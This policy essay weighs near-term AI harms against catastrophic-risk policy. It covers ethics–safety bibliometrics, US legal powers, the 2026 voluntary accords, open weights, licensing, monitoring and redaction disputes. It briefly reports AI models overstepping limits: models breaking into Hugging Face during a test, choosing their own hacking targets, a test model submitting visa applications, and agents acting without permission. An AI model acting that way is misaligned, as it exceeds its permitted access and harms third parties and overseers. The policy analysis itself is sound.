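Marsh's emphasis on government expertise only partly supports Baum's hope that near-term policy would train the right officials, because the advisers Marsh wants would have to understand chip supply chains and how AI might automate AI research. Marsh also concedes that more staff could make bad regulation more likely, but treats this as a minor concern.

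It is harder to establish whether near-term work has drawn effort from catastrophic-risk work than whether the reverse has happened. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate risks, so the study could show whether such reading makes people worry less about extinction, but the article evaluates only the claim that warnings about extinction distract from immediate harms. The Future of Life Institute's record suggests that one organisation can work on both. In October 2023 it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter asking for three American policies on present and future harms. In September 2025 it published a call to prohibit superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatures.

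Near-term policy could draw more effort away from catastrophic-risk policy if campaigners follow Trippenbach and colleagues' advice and lead with jobs and mental health. People worried about jobs may demand retraining, and parents worried about chatbots may demand age checks. Politicians could meet both demands without doing anything about Agent-4. In a 2023 *Time* article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue more optimistically that dealing with current problems could help to prevent extinction. This is true of some remedies, such as repairing bad training tasks. Campaigners who use a present harm to attract support therefore need to ask for one of those remedies by name.

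### Two groups of researchers

Both agendas rely on researchers for evidence and often for staff. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers to find out how much the fields of AI ethics and AI safety engage with each other. They took 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they took 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

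A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the papers and gave each one two scores from 1 to 4. One score was for engagement, meaning how seriously the paper discusses the other field's positions. The other was for integration, meaning how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 or 4 as high, which produces four categories:

| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
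|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

They checked the model's work by scoring 272 papers themselves. Agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means complete agreement), was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they read the model's explanations and changed their own scores when convinced. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are not an independent check, because the human judges had seen the model's explanations.

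The 95.4 percent figure is more reliable than the small ones. The human check covered only 100 of the papers that the model had classed as disengaged. If the model misclassified 1 percent of all such papers, about 34 belong in other categories. That would hardly change the 95.4 percent, but 34 is a lot compared with the 59 bridging papers.

Disengagement also sounds more hostile than it usually is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot distinguish refusal from having no reason to mention the other field. Someone writing about errors in face recognition may have nothing to say about loss of control. Only about 1.5 percent of ethics papers and 0.3 percent of safety papers were confrontational.

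The fields share more problems than this separation suggests. Researchers in both study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, how to audit companies, where training data comes from, and how people misuse AI. They also try to find out what people value and make systems act in line with it. Their reasons often differ. An ethics researcher may want an explanation so that a rejected applicant can appeal, while a safety researcher wants to know whether a model is hiding something. Better access to models would help both.

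In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship within and between the two fields. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 relevant papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then linked authors who had written together. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the field labels at random.

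They also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors. The 83.1 percent figure also overstates how divided the researchers are, since 51 percent of the authors in the network had published work matching keywords from both fields.

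Research groups can be separate without competing. If few people move between the two fields, neither field can be taking many of the other's staff, though both may still apply to the same funders. Neither study measured funding, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think may be a main cause of the hostility that does exist.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 38 safety papers and 21 ethics papers as bridging. Thirteen of the safety papers discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reports, but only one of the ethics papers did, although ethics researchers have years of experience auditing software. Legislators writing audit rules for frontier models could use that experience, but are unlikely to find it in the safety literature.

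## Existing US legal powers applied to frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Federal and state officials who wanted to act had to use older laws, including the Korean War-era Defense Production Act, laws against misleading customers, and tort law.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advised Congress to start with such laws. It argued that "the initial steps for mitigation can be very similar" for AI's present faults and its future risks. Agencies that oversee aviation, finance and communications already know how to manage risks, so they could try out a common system for reporting AI incidents before Congress made reporting mandatory. CSET also wanted standards for outside audits and clearer liability for developers who release badly tested systems.

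This is a more practical form of Baum's argument from expertise, and the incidents of 2026 exposed a weakness in it. An aviation agency would hear about a faulty autopilot. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before they had any particular use, so no single-industry agency would have been the obvious one to tell.

Nobody seemed to have a full list of the legal powers available. In November 2020 the White House budget office asked agencies which statutes let them regulate AI, and CSET knew of no result. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) later surveyed the federal powers that might apply to frontier models. LawAI concluded that a complete system for tracking and licensing advanced chips, the training of models, and their release would need new legislation. It still thought several existing powers were promising,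 including the Defense Production Act, export controls and consumer protection.

### Reports under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the president direct parts of American industry for national defence, a term Congress has repeatedly widened to include civil emergencies. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence and, according to LawAI, had last surveyed AI in 1994.

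President Biden used the Defense Production Act on AI developers in *Executive Order 14110* (2023). An executive order instructs officials and cannot by itself bind a company, so the order told the Commerce Department to demand reports, and the Act required the companies to answer. The department had begun demanding reports by 29 January 2024.

The reporting duty applied to companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, because a specialised model might be dangerous at a much smaller size. Companies had to report how they trained the model, who held its weights, how they protected the training process and the weights from theft, and what they found when they attacked the model to look for dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters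 also had to report their clusters.

Critics argued that the Act was meant to encourage production, not restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI found these arguments weak but thought the order unusual because earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one time, whereas AI companies had to keep reporting indefinitely. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had objected that even ordinary surveys would "intrude inappropriately" on business owners in peacetime. The order ended before any court ruled on whether the Act authorized it.

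Section 705 only lets the government collect information, so an official who learned from a report that a model could help make a weapon could not have used the section to stop the model's release. Another part of the Act lets the president decide which contracts a company must fulfil first, and appears to let the president allocate materials and facilities. In theory, the government could allocate chips only to developers that met its safety conditions. LawAI considered this unlikely, because no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used the Act to get more masks and ventilators made, which is much closer to the Act's original purpose than stopping a company from making something.

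President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than a year. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the Biden policies as "overreaching and harmful".

The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it. A finished regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency must normally publish a proposal and consider public comments before repealing one. Repealing a statute takes a vote of Congress. An order can take effect within months of an official thinking of it, which matters if AI is improving quickly, but the next president can revoke it with a signature. The Act was also temporary. Congress had renewed it in 2019 for six years, so even a president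 who kept the order would have needed another renewal in 2025.

Export controls have a different gap, because they could stop a company from selling a model's weights to a foreign customer but generally not from publishing them for anyone to download. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export, at least to some countries, and has used it to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. It can also list software, but the rules generally exempt software that anyone may obtain.

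### The FTC and claims about safety

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices in nearly every industry. The ban doesn't depend on a definition of AI, so the FTC easily applied it to narrow systems. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years, after the FTC accused it of wrongly treating customers as shoplifters.

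The FTC began investigating frontier developers in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation became public on 30 September. Curi (2026) first reported the FTC's document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

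The request for marketing materials alongside incident records suggests how a deception case would work. The FTC would have to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. If a company advertised that its models never left their test environments while its engineers had records of one doing so, the advertisement and the records would provide most of the evidence. The FTC would not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone had lost money.

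The FTC would find it much harder to act against a dangerous capability. A company that discloses that its model can help plan a cyberattack misleads nobody, so the FTC would have to show that the release is unfair. By statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. A general-purpose model with millions of satisfied users has large benefits to weigh against the injury. The FTC may also struggle to show that injury is likely, because even a terrible catastrophe may be improbable in any one year.

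The FTC has already had trouble with that last point. In 2016 it ruled against LabMD, a medical testing company whose patient records had leaked onto a file-sharing network, arguing that a practice could be unfair if the possible injury was large, even if its probability was low. A case about catastrophic risk would probably need the same reasoning. A federal appeals court doubted this reading of "likely" when it put the FTC's order on hold. In 2018 the court threw out the order on the separate ground that it required reasonable data security without specifying what the company had to do. An order to make a model "reasonably safe" could fail for the same reason, so the FTC would need enough technical knowledge to name the measures it wanted.

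The penalties are also limited. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the ban. It obtains an order, and can seek fines if the company then breaks it. That is a sensible way to deal with a business that keeps misleading people, but some catastrophic harms would leave no opportunity to enforce an order afterwards.

Enforcement against false safety claims may even discourage companies from making safety claims. A developer that publishes long safety reports gives investigators more statements to check than one that publishes nothing, so without a separate duty to disclose, a cautious lawyer might recommend saying less. The FTC's subpoenas partly offset this, because they can cover incidents a company has never mentioned in public. Subpoenas are probably the FTC's most useful power for the catastrophic-risk agenda, even if no case follows.

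### State suits and private suits

State attorneys general can usually enforce their states' consumer protection laws without waiting for an injured customer to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

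These suits, like the FTC's investigation, focus on the difference between what a company claimed and what its product did. The attorneys general have an advantage because their complaints describe people who came to harm. If they win, courts can impose penalties and order OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. Plaintiffs in injury suits usually have to show that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the injury. It was unclear whether such rules would apply to a chatbot, because it produces conversation and is not a physical object. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against the companion service Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide go ahead. The judge allowed claims that treated the app as a product, and declined at that stage to accept that the chatbot's words were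 protected speech.

Such cases may also help catastrophic-risk policy. The families' lawyers can demand internal documents about how a company tested its model and why it chose that release date. If courts decide that a company was negligent to release a model after ignoring its own testers, other developers will have a reason to listen to their testers' warnings about any kind of risk.

### Harms too large to compensate

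Liability makes companies careful only up to the amount they can pay. Shareholders can lose their whole investment but normally nothing more, so the shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion would lose no more from a disaster that kills 10 million people than from one that causes $1 trillion in damage.

An example with invented risks shows the effect. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. Suppose the company's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing those 10 million deaths:

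expected harm = 0.001 × 10,000,000 × $13 million = $130 billion a year

expected payment = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

Even if every court worked perfectly, the company would bear less than 1 percent of the expected harm. A precaution that cost $5 billion a year and removed the danger would be well worth the money to society, but a company that considered only its own liability would refuse it. If the same company's chatbot caused 50 deaths a year, the expected harm would be $650 million. The company could pay all of that, so liability would give it a reason to spend up to the same amount on prevention.

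Victims would recover less in real courts. After an attack with an engineered pathogen, their lawyers would have to prove which model had helped and that the help made a difference, and the developer would blame the attacker. If humans completely lost control of AI, there might be no court left to hear the case. The threat of a lawsuit also has to influence the company beforehand, and an executive who thinks the disaster is very unlikely will give that threat little weight.

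LawAI's report *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness, and compulsory insurance for some uses. Companies would pay for distant risks through annual premiums, and insurers would have their own reasons to inspect them. But insurers can go bankrupt too, so the report also suggests larger punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. A company would pay extra after a small accident that could have become a catastrophe.

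Those extra payments would have to be enormous to replace the missing $129 billion a year in the example. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. The victim of a break-in that cost $10 million could therefore normally win less than $100 million in punitive damages. Liability still suits incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where a company can pay for the damage and do better next time.

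### The White House's voluntary arrangements

President Trump's June 2026 order covers some of the same subjects as Biden's, but makes participation voluntary for developers. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for testing frontier models. The National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers by testing how good they are at cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

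Testing a model's abilities directly avoids relying on compute thresholds that become outdated. But the test covers only cyberattacks, so it could miss a model that is bad at hacking but good at designing pathogens.

The order relies on the president's general authority under the Constitution and the law, and cites no statute, such as the Defense Production Act, as a basis for demands on developers. That authority lets the president direct agencies, but not force a private company to hand over a model. The order also rules out using its framework to require developers to get a licence or approval before releasing a model.

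It does use compulsion against criminals, telling the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The main federal hacking statute generally requires that someone intended the unauthorised access, so it applies more clearly to a thief who sends an agent into a bank's network than to a laboratory whose model chose its own target during a test.

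On 29 September, after the summer's incidents, Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which is now the parent of xAI. Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The phrase in the accord's title therefore means AI of any kind.

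Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks that the companies accepted:

- controls on each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including its potential for cyber, biological and chemical attacks and for getting into computer systems by itself;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
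- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

This structure resembles the one American companies use for their accounts, but statutes support the accounting system. Public companies must have audits, auditors follow common standards, a regulator inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no such legal support. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though it states that putting the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

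On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers it would have. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in 2025.

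The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches and other incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. The leaders' first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

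On 3 December the six companies accepted deadlines. By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies are also due to hire the auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against.

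Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require working with the government and others. Two older laws could make the accord somewhat more binding. One is the FTC's ban on deception, which applies to broken promises, so a company that told customers it had an independent auditor when it did not would be taking a legal risk. A company that openly withdrew from the accord would face much less legal risk.

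The Defense Production Act could also reduce the antitrust risk of cooperation between AI companies. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but competitors who agree on how to run their businesses may break antitrust law, especially if they agree to slow down. LawAI points out that section 708 of the Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. LawAI also suggests using the section for a voluntary agreement to pause or pace the growth of training runs.

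### What the powers cover

| Power | What triggers it | What it allows | Main limit for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | A presidential decision that national defence needs the information | Compulsory reports | Cannot stop a model; the 2023 reporting duty ended in January 2025 |
| Export controls | Export of an item on the control list | Refusal of a licence | Generally exempt software that anyone can download |
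| FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive practices | Subpoenas, then orders to change a practice | Reaches false claims more easily than openly admitted dangers |
| State consumer law | Usually a misleading or unfair practice in the state | Penalties and court orders | Strongest where consumers have already come to harm |
| Private liability | An injury that somebody can trace to a company | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | Cannot collect more than the company and its insurers have |
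| June 2026 order and September accord | The company's consent | Government testing, outside audits, board review | No legal penalty for refusing |

Existing legal powers are better for obtaining information and dealing with past harm than for preventing a model's release. For catastrophic risk, the missing power is the power to block a model because it is too dangerous. Several bills in Congress would give that power to a new or existing regulator.

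Suppose a company finds in December 2026 that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. It says nothing in public and keeps using the model for its own research. The 2023 order would have required it to report the test results, but that order is no longer in force. The company has made no false claim to a customer, and nobody has been hurt, so there is no obvious case against it under consumer or liability law. If the company signed the accord, its auditor may find out and tell the board. The board could stop the work, but no existing law clearly requires it to stop or to warn the government.

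## Policies on which the two agendas conflict, 2023 to 2026

The power to block a dangerous model would do little harm to the near-term agenda if officials used it rarely. But other policies against catastrophe would reduce things that near-term campaigners value, such as outside scrutiny of companies, competition and privacy. When a policy can lower catastrophic risk only by reducing one of these, the two agendas' aims conflict, and they would still conflict if both sides had unlimited staff. A bigger budget could resolve competition for staff, time or a place in an agency's remit.

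### Open model weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model. Researchers who study bias can test it without the company's permission, and small firms can build on it without depending on a competitor. Mark Surman of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, writes in *A New Approach to Open Source AI* that the dispute over openness affects "who gets to build, audit, and compete".

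In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can open a closed model at any time but can't recall the copies once it has done so. The developer of an open model also can't see who is using it, and a malicious user can train away its safeguards and pass on the altered version. The paper concludes that developers of open models should act on weaker warning signs before release than developers of closed ones. Concordia AI, which works on catastrophic risk, produced the framework with Z.AI, which publishes open models. The framework leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, so its case for caution rests on misuse and accidents.

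The near-term side has reasons both to support and to oppose open models. Open models help people audit for bias, but they also let people remove the labels that identify AI-made images and video, which undermines campaigns against deepfakes.

In July 2026 American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that 32 companies and industry groups signed a statement against premature limits. They included Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the U.S. government debated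 a ban and decided against it.

Supporters of openness often ask how much danger a release adds to what existing models already pose, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls marginal risk. Mozilla puts open models only about four months behind closed ones, so a single release may add little. But the report warns that small additions accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raised the chance of a serious attack by 5 percent over the release before it, the chance would end up about 1.63 times as high as it began (1.05 to the tenth power).

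A rule based on capability would remove much of the conflict. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that some of the ten most downloaded open text models are about 400 times larger than others, so it makes little sense to regulate them as one class. Developers could publish weaker models freely and test the most capable ones before release. If a model failed the tests, approved researchers could still examine its weights on the developer's computers.

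Bias researchers would lose less from limits on open weights than they might fear, because open weights do not give them everything they need. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A law could make companies disclose that information without making them publish any weights. But a start-up cannot build a product on a model that it may only inspect, so the aims of competition and safety do conflict for the most capable models.

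### Licensing and costly safety duties

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Critics replied that licences would protect OpenAI from new competitors. Anthropic faced a similar accusation in 2026, when it did not sign the statement on open weights. Amodei (2026) answered in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated banning open models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

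Amodei wanted export controls on powerful chips, measures against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and safety tests for powerful models, whether open or closed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good, and noted that the company had never released one. Masnick's suspicion is most plausible for distillation, since limits on it would make Anthropic's models harder to imitate. A testing rule would also apply to Anthropic, though a rich company can more easily afford to comply.

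The size of that advantage depends on whom the rule covers. Suppose that audits, testers and paperwork cost any developer $20 million a year:

| Developer | Annual budget or revenue | Share taken by the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | $50 billion | 0.04% |
| Developer at the July FRONTIER Act's spending threshold | $333 million | 6% |
| Start-up | $40 million | 50% |
| University laboratory | $2 million | Ten times the budget |

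A duty on every developer would shut down the start-up and the laboratory. The July FRONTIER Act would spare both because its threshold is $1 billion of AI spending over three years. A 6 percent cost would keep few companies above that threshold out of the market. If more efficient training lets small developers build dangerous models, exempting them will no longer be safe, but a government could pay for their tests.

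Near-term policies can also entrench large companies, because bias audits and copyright licences for training data cost money. Near-term campaigners who support these requirements can't consistently object to a safety duty just because it is expensive. They have a stronger case against giving officials wide discretion over AI licences, since officials who meet the same few companies every week may come to share their view of the market. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk.

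Licences could also weaken people's right to sue. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many injury suits against its maker under state law. If AI licences had the same effect, a family suing over harm a chatbot did to their child might lose because the government had licensed the model after testing it for biological weapons risks. Congress could prevent this by stating in law that a licence is not a defence.

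Where no law requires outside testing, companies decide for themselves which models need it. In September 2026, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed possible questions in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), including whether companies should continue to make that decision or the law should require testing before release. Some people in the industry want to go further and are calling for a global licensing regime for superintelligence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control*. A licence required only for superintelligence would affect very few firms.

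### Monitoring users and chips

A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for people who want help with a weapon, but only if it can read users' conversations, which also contain medical worries, legal problems and political opinions. A promise to delete these conversations may not protect users. In May 2025, the court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

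Suppose that a service has a billion users, of whom 100 want help with a weapon. A detector catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else:

people rightly flagged = 0.99 × 100 = 99

people wrongly flagged ≈ 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

Only about one flagged person in 10,000 is dangerous, so employees who read every flagged account would read the conversations of a million innocent people. A second automatic check with the same accuracy would cut that million to about 1,000 and still catch 98 of the 100 dangerous people, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Two checks often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller, but a company could still let staff read only the conversations that both checks flag and quickly delete the rest.

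Encryption that hides conversations from the company prevents it from checking them for misuse, unless the check runs on the user's own device. Apple proposed a similar check in 2021 to find images of child abuse on iPhones, but abandoned it after privacy campaigners objected that governments could make it search for other things. Open models raise the same problem. As Tse and colleagues point out, people can run them locally to keep sensitive data on their premises, but then the developer can't detect misuse. Running a model locally gives a hospital and an attacker the same privacy, and no design fully serves both privacy and misuse detection.

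Many near-term campaigners also want monitoring. Parents who sue a chatbot company over a child's suicide often argue that the company should have noticed the child was in danger, and banks want companies to detect fraud. Supporters of the near-term agenda therefore disagree about privacy among themselves, as well as with supporters of the catastrophic-risk agenda.

Monitoring chips is less intrusive. A register of advanced chips, like the one Marsh proposed, would record who owns them and need not include anything users type. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs. Devices built into the chips are more contentious. Nvidia argued in 2025 that a "kill switch" or back door would give hackers a way in. A rule that covers only large data centres, and records computing power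 but no content, would avoid most of the loss of privacy, but it would become less useful if smaller clusters could train dangerous models.

### Withholding evidence

Almost nobody in either camp wants companies to publish instructions for making a pathogen. It is harder to decide whether companies should publish evidence that the public needs to judge a risk but that might also help other developers move faster.

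In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had seen internal data, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot check whether METR chose the right one.

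METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders have little information with which to challenge either judgement.

The British committee asked for the full text, but Pip White, Anthropic's head in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. White called the redacted information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

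The company's reason for secrecy appeals to people worried about catastrophic risk as well as to shareholders, since those who fear a race towards superintelligence should not want every competitor to learn how to speed up. But the same reason could justify keeping almost any commercial secret. People on the near-term side know this problem from sentencing software. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let judges use a score that predicts reoffending, with warnings, although its maker kept the formula secret.

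In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that the catastrophic-risk side also needs openness. Cotra says public reports are the main way competing companies learn about each other's safety work, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Cotra adds that published evidence lets outside scientists help set standards and lets people see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

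Companies do not always redact heavily, though. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from noted exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The report was about the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside the companies, and competitors may have less to gain from that subject than from research methods.

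The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied to White the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons for not publishing something do not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee. This compromise would serve both sides fairly well, although the MPs would need expert help and could not explain in public what had persuaded them. It would work better if an independent official, instead of the company, decided which details had to stay secret.

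Voluntary access is a weak basis for any such arrangement. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. People in the UK feared that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

### What public institutes study

The institute that Anthropic turned down began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth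 and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", which is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. Kyle also said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That scheme opened in 2023 with about £400,000 in grants, while the taskforce that became the institute started the same year with £100 million.

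Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the UK AI Safety Institute's remit, and said it was unclear whether anybody still had a plan for addressing it. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could lead to AI being approved for military use before it was ready, and wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as the change in remit.

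The institute kept its catastrophic-risk work on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. In a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah, Kyle (2025) added that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He also told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed.

Some near-term work also benefited. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. But the security framing favours harms caused by criminals over those caused by employers, police forces or welfare offices, so the new remit leaves out, for example, people wrongly accused by a biased benefits system.

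The US Commerce Department made a similar change in June 2025, when it turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. According to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", make voluntary agreements with companies, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation. It would also continue to test and evaluate systems, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

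Both agendas lost something in this case. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes a turn from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. "Demonstrable" is also an awkward standard for loss of control, because testing is too late once loss of control has been fully demonstrated. But the office and its staff remained, and by late 2026 members of Congress wanted to give CAISI much stronger powers.

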